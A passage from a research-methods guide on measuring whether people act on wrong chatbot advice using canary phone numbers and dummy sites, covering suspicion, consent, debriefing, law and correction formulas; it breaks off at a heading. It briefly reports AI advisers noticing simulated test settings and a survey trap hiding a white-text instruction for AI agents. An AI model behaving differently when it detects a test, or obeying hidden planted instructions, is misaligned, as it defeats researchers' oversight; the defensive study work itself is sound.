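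Information may have leaked even if the gap is small. If the rates were 40% and 38%, the interval would run from about −5 to 9 points, so there could still be a substantial leak. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,000 conversations of each kind, which are fairly cheap to run because they need no participants. The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, and 400 runs of the same question give the tester much less information than 400 different questions do. It's better to use many questions and run each one in both versions.

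The comparison holds only for the version of the adviser that the tester used. Habdank found that two Grok models differed greatly in how much they noticed in the same habitat, and Järviniemi and colleagues found more awareness of simulation in each successive OpenAI model they tested. Companies sometimes update a chatbot without changing its name, so the tester should record the exact version where possible and repeat a smaller version of the comparison during a long study.

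## Keeping the participant from noticing the test

The traveller may notice the test even if the adviser doesn't. She knows how payment pages normally work, she remembers the consent form, and she can talk to other people in the study. If she decides that researchers run the refund line, whether she calls it is weak evidence of what she would do with the same answer at home.

### What gives a stand-in away

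Some signs affect only websites, while others affect any test with recruited participants.

| What the participant notices | Stand-ins affected | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The browser warns that the site is deceptive | Links, login pages, checkouts, booking sites | Not copying a real company's design, and opening the page daily in the common browsers |
| The web address is unfamiliar | Links, login pages, checkouts, booking sites | A site name like the one in the adviser's answer |
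| No search finds the company | Checkouts and booking sites with an invented brand | A real shop or hotel as a partner |
| Card fields react oddly | Checkouts and paid bookings | Stopping before the card fields |
| No confirmation email arrives | Checkouts and bookings | Explaining the test at once, or sending an email |
| The consent form names the topic | Any test with recruited participants | A true but broader description |
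| Other participants talk about the study | Any test with recruited participants | A short study period |

A monitored telephone number has fewer of these problems than a website, because callers see no page or card fields. An empty software package has hardly any, because programmers find out it is empty only after their download has been recorded.

A browser warning damages a study the most because it stops people who had no doubts of their own. Browsers check for phishing pages, which imitation login pages closely resemble. If a popular browser starts blocking the refund page on the third day of a study, far fewer people will start a claim, and the tester may mistake the drop for good judgement. Plotting visits by browser and by day would reveal the problem.

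A missing confirmation email can't affect whether someone presses "Pay", because they notice it only afterwards. But it may prompt them to cancel, which distorts the count of reversals, or to warn other participants. If 30% of participants call the refund line on the first day and 18% on the fifth, earlier participants may have warned later ones, although people who join late may also differ from those who join early.

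The consent form is the easiest place to avoid revealing the test. It can describe the project as "a study of how people use chatbots to sort out travel problems" instead of "a study of how people respond to wrong AI advice". The first description is also true, and it doesn't make participants suspicious.

### Holding back and playing along

The thought "this is only a study" can make people less willing to act, or more willing.

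Olson and Raz (2020) describe an emergency during an experiment. Most of the participants in the room thought it was part of the study, and one still had doubts after the paramedics arrived. A traveller who thinks the refund line is part of a study has little reason to call it, because she won't expect anyone there to be able to give her a refund.

Other participants play along. Orne (1962) opened *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* with a remark from 1908 about participants' "cheerful willingness to assist the investigator". He discussed "demand characteristics", the cues from which participants infer what a researcher hopes to find. Participants may also assume that a study must be safe. Orne explains that when researchers asked people to do apparently dangerous things, they inferred from the request itself that it was safe to comply. A traveller who believes that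 a university wouldn't let her lose money may call a number that she would otherwise distrust.

Computer security researchers have also had this problem. LERSSE's *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011) reports a large difference between what participants did in a laboratory study of browser warnings and what they said they would do on their own computers. They attributed the difference to the safety of the laboratory.

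The two effects can cancel out. If 50 people call only because they feel safe and 50 others don't call because they see no point, the total number of calls stays the same even though the test has changed 100 decisions.

Some evidence suggests that suspicion matters less than this. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes an experiment by Krasnow and colleagues in which more than 600 people played economic games, such as dividing money with someone else. Suspicious and trusting participants behaved alike, and the analysis favoured "no effect" by more than 30 to 1. *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* (Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser, 2022) tested the honesty of more than 2,000 people with coin flips and die rolls. Misleading people about the study's purpose made no difference, even when the researchers deliberately made them suspicious.

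These results are reassuring about tasks in which suspicion gives people no reason to change their behaviour. In a dice game, for example, someone who suspects that the researchers are studying honesty can still earn the same money by lying. Suspicion probably matters more in a test with a stand-in action, because a traveller who suspects that the refund line is fake no longer has a reason to call it.

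The tester can discourage people from playing along by paying everyone the same amount whether or not they act, and telling them so. It also helps if the call happens at home after the chat has ended. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?*, the psychologist Olivier Klein suggests running a second version of the study in which participants deliberately act as they think the researchers expect. If the same effect appears in both versions, a wish to please may explain it.

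### When a careful person checks

A sensible traveller may check the refund line's number before she calls. If she does so on the airline's own contact page, she will find a different number, just as she would outside the study, so the test measures her caution correctly.

A participant can notice the test by searching for the stand-in. If it is a dummy shop, she will find nothing, or she will find the study's ethics page, whereas a real shop usually has reviews or complaints. Careful people then reject the advice for a reason that wouldn't exist in real life, so measured uptake is too low. Forbidding searches would make measured uptake too high instead.

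*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured how often people check a chatbot's answers when they can search the web. The study asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Participants saw a chatbot's answer to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. They could click a button to search Google for the question, and a browser extension recorded the address of every page they visited.

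Of the 199 people, 82 (41%) visited at least one ordinary website for every question and 63 (32%) never visited any. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. Whether the answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference.

Checking advice seems to be mostly a personal habit. If a stand-in fails when someone searches for it, the test will keep losing people who have this habit. Improving the advised page won't solve this, because people mostly check elsewhere. Only 1% of the ordinary websites that participants visited were linked in the chatbot's answers.

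Checking didn't reliably protect people either, since visiting more websites didn't predict better answers. However, Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict. People can check an airline's telephone number much more conclusively by looking at its contact page.

The researchers' figures may not apply to ordinary chatbot users. The search button encouraged people to check. Most recruits also abandoned the study after the introduction, which the researchers attribute to the extension. People who accept tracking may be more trusting than average, or they may check more because they know someone is watching.

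### Asking about suspicion afterwards

A tester can ask people at the end whether they suspected anything, but a question like "Did you realise the number was fake?" suggests the answer. It's better to start with open questions and then ask more specific ones. *Joy and compassion as prosocial antidotes to aggression*, an experiment that used an actor to provoke people, began with "What do you think this study was about?" and then asked for impressions of the other participant. *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers*, a study of economic decisions, gave people progressively clearer hints and let them answer privately in writing.

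For the refund line, the questions could be:

1. What do you think this study was about?
2. What did you think of the chatbot's answer about your refund?
3. Did anything about the telephone number seem unusual?
4. Did you ever think that the number might belong to the researchers? If so, when, and did it change what you did?

Each question should appear on its own page, and participants shouldn't be able to go back and change earlier answers.

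Two or more people should then score the answers without knowing which participants called. They need to distinguish suspicion of the study from suspicion of the advice. "I thought the researchers had set this up" suggests that the participant noticed the test, while "I thought the number might be a scam" expresses a doubt that could have protected her in real life. If the scorers count both as suspicion of a test, they will mistake good judgement for a flaw in the design.

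Questions about suspicion are hard to time because callers learn about the test during the call. A caller may then claim that she knew all along, while someone who didn't call may still know nothing when she answers. It is somewhat reassuring that in the experiments in *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion*, admitting the deception before asking about suspicion didn't increase how much people reported.

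Even well-ordered questions may miss a lot of suspicion because, Klein warns, people don't always admit to having guessed a study's purpose. The Association for Psychological Science reports that nobody has systematically validated these questions. In a review of 1,130 studies from a social psychology journal, 75% used some form of deception but only 12% reported asking about suspicion. The answers are good for finding faults in a pilot study but a poor basis for deciding whose data to keep.

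### Why dropping suspicious people biases the result

Suppose 1,000 travellers receive the wrong number. Afterwards, 200 say they suspected a test. Of those 200, 5% had called, compared with 30% of the other 800.

uptake among everyone = (10 + 240) ÷ 1,000 = 25%

uptake without the suspicious people = 240 ÷ 800 = 30%

The 30% is the right figure for all 1,000 people only if the suspicious ones would otherwise have called as often as the rest. It may look more accurate because it leaves out people whom the stand-in failed to convince, but those people may be unusually careful. If only 5% of them would have called in real life, as in the test, the right figure is 25%. The true figure could well lie between 25% and 30%, unless suspicion made some people more willing to call. The tester should report both figures and register the figure for all participants as the main result.

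Suspicion is also more common in some groups than in others. Psychologist David Chester told the Association for Psychological Science that groups scientists have exploited have good reason to distrust research. Excluding suspicious participants may therefore disproportionately remove members of those groups.

When a study compares two kinds of advice, excluding people who suspected a test can create a difference where none exists. Suppose 250 of 1,000 people call after a confident answer, and 250 of another 1,000 call after a hesitant one. The confident answer makes 200 people suspect a test, and 10 of them call. The hesitant answer makes 40 people suspicious, and 2 of them call. Excluding the suspicious people leaves uptake at 30% after the confident answer (240 of 800) and about 26% after the hesitant one (248 of 960). Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment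 variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers often distort their estimates by conditioning on something the experiment may have changed.

Suspicion can be much more common in one group than another. *Social inclusion, but not exclusion, delays attentional disengagement from direct gaze* used a computer ball game in which fictitious players left some participants out. The researchers dropped 11 suspicious participants, nine from the group that was left out and two from the group that was included. Dropping them didn't change which results were statistically significant.

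In *Moral echoes*, a study of responses to music, 16 people guessed the purpose, and nine of them came from a single group out of four. The researchers published the analysis both with and without these people, so readers can see that one of the results was no longer significant without them.

Excluding people for carelessness can cause the same problem. Yazan and colleagues dropped 32 of their 231 participants, including anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. Some of these people may simply have trusted the chatbot. If none of the 32 visited an ordinary website, including them would raise the share of participants who never did from 32% to 41%.

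### Participants who use their own AI

Some participants let an AI system answer for them. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between people who get help with parts of a study and people who let an AI agent complete all of it. It cites research in which up to 24% of online workers used a language model despite being asked not to.

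In Rilla and colleagues' own pilot, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some of the answers were obviously AI-written, but copying and pasting alone doesn't prove AI use. For the main study, they blocked pasting and added several checks. One was an instruction for AI systems to include the word "hazelnut", written in white text that people couldn't see. It caught 16 participants (1.6%), but only two of them had low scores on Google's automatic bot check. Several other participants passed all the checks but gave identical nonsensical answers.

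A tester of AI advice can't simply adopt these defences. Blocking copy and paste would stop a traveller from copying the refund number and look strange. A stern warning against AI use might also make people wonder what the study is about. Rilla and colleagues point out that strict controls can increase suspicion even among people who don't use AI.

As with automated link visits, the tester should count a traveller who tells an agent to claim the refund as having acted on the advice. But if an agent completes the whole study, no person has received the advice. The best time to screen out such agents is before random assignment, when the advice can't yet have influenced who fails the check. A check that uses white text can also mislead blind participants who rely on screen readers, so a failed check should lead to a closer look, not automatic exclusion.

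Asking another chatbot whether the refund page is genuine is a normal way to check advice, so the tester shouldn't ban it. Rilla and colleagues give no figures for this, but in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, roughly four in ten people opened another AI tool or an AI search summary at least once. People who tended to use such sources gave more correct answers, but they may have been better at the task for other reasons. Using more of these sources than usual for a particular question didn't help.

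If the traveller consults a second chatbot, it can also recognise the test and tell them. The tester can't see that conversation, so the precautions that hide the stand-in from the adviser have to work against other chatbots too. At the end, the tester should ask people whether they consulted another AI system and what it told them, and keep them in the count whatever they answer.

### Tests without deception

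A tester could avoid many of these leaks by not deceiving participants. Many economists oppose deception in experiments, partly because they fear it makes participants distrust later studies. Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) reviewed psychology research and concluded that people do become more suspicious after a deceptive study. Krasnow and colleagues found no such link, so the practical case against deception remains uncertain. There is also a moral objection. Many participants in the study by Rahwan and colleagues had reservations about researchers giving a false purpose, and Rahwan and colleagues recommend doing so only as a last resort.

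Testers can avoid deceiving participants without telling them everything. *Deception in Experiments* quotes the economist Hey, who sees "a world of difference" between not telling people something and telling them something false. A tester can therefore say that a study is about travel and chatbots without mentioning that it concerns wrong answers.

The stand-in itself is harder to defend than leaving the study's purpose out of the consent form. If the tester's software presents a research number as the airline's, or a recording says "You have reached the refund line", the tester has given the participant false information.

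A tester has at least three honest alternatives:

- **Warn people and use real stakes.** The tester says that some of the adviser's answers are wrong, then lets people spend a real budget on its recommendations. This shows how well people separate good advice from bad when they are on guard, but it can't show how often they act when they expect the adviser to be right.
- **Observe ordinary behaviour.** Volunteers agree to share their chats and browsing history. The acts are real and the tester doesn't need a stand-in, but the tester has to wait for mistakes and can't knowingly let someone act on a harmful one.
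- **Get permission for occasional tests.** Volunteers agree that, at some point over six months, the researchers may test them with a false answer. Nobody knows when the test will come, so people may relax after the first few weeks. The answer is still false when it arrives, but they have agreed to that in advance. People who refuse to join may be more careful than those who accept.

Participants may not believe the tester even when the tester is honest. In the charity-lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, the researchers told everyone there was no deception, but only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they had talked to a human.

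## Protecting participants and bystanders

A traveller who calls a canary number can't lose money to whoever answers, but she can miss a refund deadline, feel foolish, or pass the wrong number to a friend. The tester has duties to her from before recruitment until nobody else can take over the number.

### Before: review, consent and permission

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) checks university research on people. Participants normally learn what a study is about before they agree to join, but federal rules let a board approve a study that tells them less, or one that doesn't ask them at all. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* sets out four conditions:

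- The study involves no more than minimal risk.
- Changing or waiving consent doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare.
- The study couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise.
- Participants get the missing information afterwards, whenever possible.

Phishing researchers often need an ethics board to waive consent completely. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) got such a waiver for the Indiana University experiment in *Social Phishing*, which sent students emails that seemed to come from friends. A refund-line test with recruited participants needs a smaller exception, because they have agreed to join a study and the consent form omits only part of its purpose. The University of Utah calls this an "Alteration of Consent" and requires researchers to apply for one if their study involves deception.

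The first condition rules out some false advice altogether, such as a wrong dose of a medicine, which could injure someone before anyone corrects it. A wrong refund number may waste only a few minutes.

Finn and Jakobsson make the best-known defence of deceptive phishing studies in *Designing and Conducting Phishing Experiments*. One of them ran such studies and the other sat on the board that reviewed them. They argue that such a study shouldn't harm participants' welfare if the researchers protect any personal information people give away. They add that it doesn't violate participants' rights, since federal rules allow deception and there is no recognised absolute right to know the truth. In *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?*, a post on the blog of the internet research centre CAIDA, kc (2009) quotes their argument and disputes it.

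The argument about welfare is weaker for AI advice than for phishing. A phishing email harms people through the information they hand over, so securing that information removes most of the danger. False guidance can also harm people who give the tester no information, because they go on believing it. The argument about rights shows only that regulators permit the deception, so participants may still have good reason to object.

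In reply, kc points out that there are options between full deception and no study. Volunteers who agree to a long study, like the six months of occasional tests described earlier, may behave much as usual, and researchers could measure how much consent changes the results. Even if honest methods underestimate how often people act on AI advice, the figure may still be high enough to persuade companies and regulators to act. In the refund line example, it would already be alarming if 15% of forewarned travellers called a wrong number.

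A tester who does deceive people should deceive no more of them than necessary. Critics of the Indiana experiment asked whether it had used too many, and in their slides on it Jagatic and colleagues show how they chose the number:

people needed = (1.96 ÷ margin of error)² × rate × (1 − rate)

If the tester expects 30% of travellers to call, they would have to deceive about 320 people to get a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and about 1,290, four times as many, to halve that margin to 2.5 points.

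A pilot also helps by catching mistakes before the full study. Because of a coding error, one version of the Indiana email reached 260 people in garbled form, and some took it for a virus. The researchers had deceived those people without testing what they had planned to test.

The tester also needs permission from any organisation whose name the study uses. When Tu and colleagues couldn't get it, they invented a department for their telephone scam at Arizona State University. On the refund line, the adviser names the airline and the tester adds only a number, but the traveller will still assume the number is the airline's. If the airline refuses permission, the tester can invent an airline and give participants imaginary bookings, though this makes the study somewhat less realistic.

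Whoever will receive the complaints should know about the study in advance. Tu and colleagues gave the university's security staff the list of people they would call and the numbers they would call from, so that the help desk could reassure anyone who reported the scam.

### During: little data and a way out

The tester should collect only what the counting rule and the correction require. For the refund line, that isn't much.

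| Record | What it is for | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's code and time of call | Counting her once, within the time limit | Keep it |
| Her own telephone number | Matching calls when participants share a canary number | Delete it after matching |
| Keys she presses | Showing how far she went | Keep only the fact that she pressed one |
| Her voice | Nothing | Don't record it |
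| The chat | Checking what advice she received | Remove names and booking details |
| Her email address | Sending the correction | Store it apart from the results |

Some testers replace telephone numbers with hashes, which are strings of characters calculated from the numbers, but this doesn't make the data anonymous. A UK mobile number is 07 followed by nine digits, so a computer can hash all billion possibilities and find the match. A random code is safer, provided the tester eventually deletes the list that links codes to people.

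Limiting the data can make the results less certain. Tu and colleagues recorded that people had pressed a digit but not which one, and accepted the added uncertainty because they considered ethics more important. Occasionally a design protects people without much loss, as when Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz had users log in at the genuine auction site.

A stand-in should also give people no reason to keep trying once it has recorded the act. The Indiana site instead showed a false message after each successful login, saying the server was overloaded and asking the student to try again later, because Jagatic and colleagues wanted to count how many people would stay deceived. Some students came back and entered their passwords more than 80 times. The refund line should never tell callers that all lines are busy, even though real refund lines often do.

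Some participants will have a real problem, such as a cancelled flight, and a wrong answer could cost them a refund. The tester can ask about current claims before random assignment and give correct answers to anyone who has one. Someone should also watch the chats during the study and switch off false guidance for anyone who mentions an emergency, a deadline or serious distress.

A study needs a stopping rule, such as a pause after the first report of lost money. After complaints, the IRB paused the telephone study for about 12 hours, reviewed the procedure and let the study continue. A tester who plans for a pause can also decide beforehand how to count people who received the advice just before it.

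### Should the tester tell people afterwards?

Debriefing means telling participants what the study was about and how it deceived them. Northern Illinois University expects researchers to correct any misconceptions, explain why they thought the deception was necessary and offer to let participants withdraw their data.

Finn and Jakobsson question whether researchers should debrief participants after phishing studies in people's ordinary surroundings. Someone who deletes a fake email and forgets about it is no worse off, but she may feel tricked or watched if a message then tells her that researchers targeted her. Finn and Jakobsson suggest that debriefing might itself harm participants, and that this partly justifies leaving it out.

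kc objects that people would be upset about the deception itself, so the argument against debriefing uses the harm of deceiving them as a reason to deceive them completely. That is a strong reply on whether the study was fair to begin with, but it doesn't answer the narrower point that learning about the deception afterward can make someone feel worse. Centenary College accepts that, in rare cases, debriefing does more harm than the deception, and gives the example of a participant whom researchers selected because peers had voted them unattractive.

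People may object after a debriefing, as some did in the Indiana experiment. It involved 1,731 people, 921 who received the emails and 810 whose names and addresses the researchers used as the false senders. The support centre received 30 complaints, equal to 1.7% of the number of people involved. Some people called for the researchers to be fired or prosecuted. Most of the 440 posts on the study's blog were supportive, but anyone could post anonymously, and some outsiders abused the people who had complained.

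The low complaint rate may hide a lot of distress, because people who feel ashamed often keep quiet. Nobody on the blog admitted falling for the email. Aalto University's *Emotions help explain why people click phishing emails* reports that people who clicked a simulated phishing link in a more recent experiment felt ashamed, disappointed and guilty.

But withholding the debriefing would have caused distress too. Some of the 810 supposed senders heard from friends about emails they had never written, and thought their computers had a virus. They may have changed passwords and installed software needlessly, and they learned what had really happened only from the debriefing.

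The case for telling people about the test is much stronger for false AI guidance than for phishing. A traveller who was given a wrong number for a refund line and didn't call it may still believe the number is right, and may call it next month. The tester has to correct her belief, and can hardly do so without explaining where the number came from.

### Making the correction work

Everyone who received a false answer needs a correction, including people who ignored the answer or left early. The correction should begin with the facts they need, for example, "The refund number you were given is wrong. The airline's number is on the back of your ticket." The explanation of the study can follow.

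People may not read a long explanation. In the company phishing study reported in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, employees rarely read the training page that followed a mistake, partly because they had no time. Some also misunderstood the simulation. The tester can check that participants understood by asking one question at the end, such as which number they would call now, and can then contact anyone who gets it wrong.

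The same study found that employees handled later phishing emails about as well whether they were told about the test at once or a day later. This finding about later behaviour doesn't justify waiting a day to correct false advice, because a traveller can lose a refund in that time.

Substitution replaces only the telephone number, so the tester also has to check the rest of the adviser's answer for errors. If the adviser invented a 90-day deadline too, a correction that mentions only the number will leave the more serious mistake in place. Participants may have shared the advice, so the correction should ask them to tell anyone they passed it on to.

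A message saying "this was only a test" can look like another scam. Some Indiana students thought the researchers had broken into their email accounts. It's best to send the debriefing through the chat window or the recruitment site, never ask for personal details in it, and name a university office that participants can look up for themselves. Northwestern University expects a knowledgeable member of the research team to carry out the debriefing and give participants a chance to ask questions. Callers can't ask questions of a recording, so one played at the end of a call should give them a way to reach a person.

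### Letting people withdraw

Participants who learn the truth afterwards can at least decide whether the tester may use their data. The University of Utah has a form on which they can demand that researchers destroy it immediately. Daemen University's *Debriefing Checklist* gives people at least 48 hours to decide, which helps those who are too embarrassed or angry to think clearly at first. The tester needs to keep the list that links codes to people until that period ends, because without it nobody can tell which data to remove.

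Withdrawals can bias the count, because people who acted on the advice have more reason to withdraw. Suppose 300 of 1,000 travellers call, and then 30 of the callers and 7 of the others withdraw. Measured uptake falls from 30% to 28% (270 of 963). The tester no longer knows which of the 37 had called, but can report a range for uptake, from 27% if none of them had to 30.7% if all of them had. In the Indiana experiment only seven people asked to leave, so the effect would have been tiny.

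### People who never joined the study

A stand-in also affects people outside the study. A stranger may misdial and reach the refund line, or a participant's brother may open the link she sent him. These people haven't agreed to take part, so the tester should delete any record that doesn't match a participant, keeping only a count of such records. The notice at the endpoint should make sense to them as well.

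Programmers who download an empty package are in the same position, except that the tester cannot contact them. The tester should use the package's description page to explain who uploaded it and why, and to name the package the programmers probably wanted.

A large test can also burden the organisation that hosts it. Tu and colleagues' calls to Arizona State University's staff overloaded the university's telephone lines, and the telephone office blocked some of the calls until the researchers reduced the calling rate.

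People whose private phone numbers are given out by AI systems already get unwanted calls. In her report on chatbots and private telephone numbers, Guo mentions a Reddit user who complained that strangers looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith had been calling him for about a month. She couldn't verify his claim. DeleteMe, a company that removes people's data from the internet, told her that customer queries about generative AI had risen by 400% in seven months, to a few thousand. The company sells a remedy for the problem and has a business relationship with MIT Technology Review, which published the report.

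Chatbots' privacy rules don't seem to prevent them from giving out private phone numbers. According to Tech Times' *AI Chatbots Can Leak Your Personal Contact Including Phone Numbers, Sensitive Data* (2026), Grok, Claude and Perplexity refused to give out people's contact details, and Gemini declined to reveal private numbers. Yet Gemini gave Daniel Abraham's number to someone who had asked about a payment app, so nothing in the question suggested the answer would contain private information.

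Substitution protects these owners during a test because participants never see their numbers. But the tester still has a log of wrong numbers and may want to know whom they belong to. Phoning each one would add to the nuisance, so the tester should check public directories and company websites first, followed by at most one call from a researcher who explains the reason. The tester should tell the AI company about any private numbers and leave them out of the published data, because a future model could learn them from it.

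### Recording, personal data and impersonation

Laws differ from place to place, and a test that crosses a border may fall under two sets of rules. A tester needs local legal advice on at least three matters.

US federal law generally allows a person to record a call if one party to it consents (18 U.S.C. § 2511), but California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation (Penal Code § 632). A phone line that logs key presses and never records speech avoids most of this problem.

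In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a telephone number as personal data if it can be linked to an individual. Article 5 limits collection to what is necessary for the purpose. Article 13 requires anyone who collects data directly from people to tell them, at that moment, who is collecting it and why, which makes it difficult to hide a test's purpose. The research exception in Article 14 covers only data obtained from another source. Dummy checkouts are also subject to separate rules on payment data.

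**Impersonation.** Jagatic and colleagues report that one complaint about the Indiana experiment was that deceiving people about a sender's identity might be illegal. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule (16 CFR Part 461) forbids falsely posing as a business in commerce. Whether that covers a study that sells nothing is a question for a lawyer. In England and Wales, fraud under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006 requires dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss. A harmless refund line probably doesn't meet that test, but the airline could still sue over the use of its name.

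### Closing down the stand-in

After data collection ends, participants may still have the refund site's address in a saved chat, and an AI system may have picked it up from the web. If the tester lets the registration lapse, a scammer can buy the site name and receive anyone who visits it. Renewal usually costs little, so the tester should plan to keep the name for years.

Telephone numbers are harder to keep. At £1 a month each, 200 canary numbers cost £2,400 a year. But if the tester gives up a number too soon, its next owner will get refund calls. Federal Communications Commission rules in the United States make telephone companies wait at least 45 days before reassigning a disconnected number, and a traveller could easily find it in an old chat after that. The tester can keep each number until it has gone several months without a relevant call, and should budget for this when deciding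 how many to rent.

A checklist for closing down:

1. Switch off the false answers and the substitution software, and remove any planted pages.
2. Send the correction to everyone who received false guidance, and follow up on messages that fail to arrive.
3. Replace the stand-in with a short notice that gives the real number or address and stops logging visitors.
4. When the withdrawal period ends, delete contact details and the list linking codes to people.
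5. Put site names, telephone numbers and package names in an institution's account, with automatic renewal and a named person in charge.
6. Release a telephone number only after it has gone quiet. Keep the site and package names.
7. Tell the ethics board, the help desk and any partner company that the test is over, and report anything that went wrong.

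## Estimating the real rate from the stand-in rate

Suppose 500 travellers ask for a refund line, the tester's software replaces the adviser's wrong number with a canary number, and 150 travellers call it. The stand-in rate is 30%, but the tester wants to know how many of the 500 would have called the adviser's number. A short formula can estimate this, but it requires two figures that testers rarely have.

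### A formula for two kinds of error

A stand-in can miss people who would have acted in real life, for example because they guess that the number belongs to researchers. It can also count people who wouldn't have acted, such as callers who feel safe because they are in a study. The formula uses four rates:

- r is the real rate, the share of people who would act at the real endpoint.
- s is the share of those people who act at the stand-in.
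- q is the share of everyone else who act at the stand-in.
- p is the stand-in rate, the share of all participants who act at the stand-in.

The stand-in rate combines the two groups:

p = s × r + q × (1 − r)

Solving for the real rate gives:

r = (p − q) ÷ (s − q)

If s is 0.90 and q is 0.15, the real rate on the refund line is (0.30 − 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20, or 20%. So 100 of the 500 travellers would have called the adviser's number, and 90 of those 100 call the canary number. Of the other 400, 60 also call it. That makes 150 calls, two-fifths of them from people who wouldn't have called the adviser's number.

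Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct for medical tests that miss some infections and give some false positives. The earlier correction for stray calls is the special case where s is 1.

The same stand-in can be accurate for a common act and badly wrong for a rare one. If 60% of travellers would really call, the two errors cancel out and the stand-in rate is also 60%. If only 2% would call, the stand-in rate is 16.5%, about eight times the real rate, because q applies to everyone who would not call, which is now nearly all travellers. For rare acts, the tester should therefore concentrate on keeping q low.

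### How precise is the estimate?

If the tester knows s and q exactly, the only uncertainty comes from having just 500 participants:

standard error of p = √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0205

95% margin of error for r = 1.96 × 0.0205 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.054

The 95% interval for the real rate runs from about 0.15 to 0.25. Its margin is a third wider than the stand-in rate's because the formula divides by 0.75.

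In practice the tester has to estimate s and q from other people, which adds uncertainty. Suppose s comes from 100 people who would act and q from another 100 who wouldn't. If Vp, Vs and Vq are the squared standard errors of the three rates, the margin is approximately:

1.96 × √(Vp + r² × Vs + (1 − r)² × Vq) ÷ (s − q) ≈ 0.093

The interval now runs from about 0.11 to 0.29. Most of the added uncertainty comes from q, because q applies to the 80% of people who wouldn't call. Recruiting 5,000 travellers instead of 500 would only narrow the margin from 9.3 points to 7.8, so the tester would do better to measure q on more people.

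A tester with no measurements of s and q can still show how much the answer depends on them. With a stand-in rate of 30%, the real rate would be:

| | s = 0.80 | s = 0.90 | s = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.10 | 29% | 25% | 22% |
| q = 0.15 | 23% | 20% | 18% |
| q = 0.20 | 17% | 14% | 13% |

Publishing a table like this is more honest than publishing a single corrected figure based on guesses. If the formula gives a negative number, the assumed q is too high or the real rate is close to zero.

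### Comparing two kinds of advice

Many testers want to compare two answers, such as a confident one and a hesitant one. If s and q are the same for both answers, the difference between their stand-in rates is the difference between their real rates multiplied by s − q.

Suppose 30% of people would really call after a confident answer and 20% after a hesitant one. The stand-in rates are 37.5% and 30%, so a real gap of 10 points appears as 7.5. The two answers still rank in the right order, but the tester needs roughly 1.8 times as many people to detect the smaller gap.

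Comparing stand-in rates may mislead if one answer makes people more suspicious of the test. Suppose the confident answer seems too good to be true, and s falls to 0.70 and q to 0.10 in that group. That group's stand-in rate is then 28%, below the 30% for the hesitant answer, and the tester concludes that confidence puts people off. Dropping the suspicious participants isn't a safe fix, because it can also create a false difference.

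*Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) makes a similar point about economic experiments. Researchers often compare people's average choices with and without real money at stake. Fitzgerald shows that this comparison doesn't reveal whether real stakes change the effect of a treatment, such as adding a sustainability label to a food product. In data from three recent experiments, using hypothetical stakes sometimes biased the average choice and the treatment effect in opposite directions.

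The right check varies the answer and the endpoint together. For the refund line, the tester would randomly assign each person to a confident or hesitant answer and to the real endpoint or the stand-in, then see whether the difference in how often people act on the two answers is the same at both endpoints.

With 500 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error for the difference between the two gaps is about 8 points, far too wide to detect a 10-point gap shrinking to 7.5. Narrowing the margin to 2.5 points would take about 20,000 people in total.

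### Measuring the two errors

To learn s and q, the tester must let some people take the real action, which is acceptable only if the advice is correct and the action is safe. Signing a genuine petition, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, is one such action. For the refund line, the tester can, with the airline's agreement, give people a correct phone number that logs each call and connects them to the airline.

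The simplest design randomly assigns half of the participants to the real line and half to the stand-in. Suppose 40% call the real line and 45% call the stand-in. This is a fair comparison of the average rates, but nobody faced both endpoints, so the tester can't see which individuals the stand-in missed or wrongly counted. Many pairs of errors would produce the same 45%:

| s | q | Stand-in rate when the real rate is 40% | Real rate if a later test shows 30% |
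|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.08 | 45% | 24% |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 45% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 45% | 10% |

The tester can narrow this down by repeating the experiment with another piece of safe advice that fewer people follow. If 10% call the real line and 22.5% call the stand-in, only the middle row fits both results. This works only if s and q are the same for both pieces of advice, which the tester has to assume.

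The alternative is to offer each person both endpoints, one after the other. Suppose 400 people do this:

| | Called the stand-in | Didn't call the stand-in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the real line | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Didn't call the real line | 36 | 204 | 240 |

Here s is 144 ÷ 160 = 0.90 and q is 36 ÷ 240 = 0.15.

The first offer can change how a person responds to the second. A traveller who has already claimed her refund has no reason to call again, and one who has been told "this was a test" will be wary of the second offer. The tester should use two separate problems, such as refunds for different trips, and leave a few weeks between them. The tester should also randomise whether the stand-in or the real endpoint comes first, and explain the test only after both offers are finished.

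Some evidence suggests that facing both versions makes the gap look larger. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they really paid. The gap was larger when the same people gave both figures than when different people did.

People are also inconsistent. Someone who calls a refund line in March may not bother in April, even if both lines are real, and that would appear in the table as a failure of the stand-in. A third group that gets the real line both times would show how often this happens. If only 92% of the people in this group who call the first time also call the second time, an s of 0.90 is about the best a stand-in can do.

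### Why safe advice may give the wrong values

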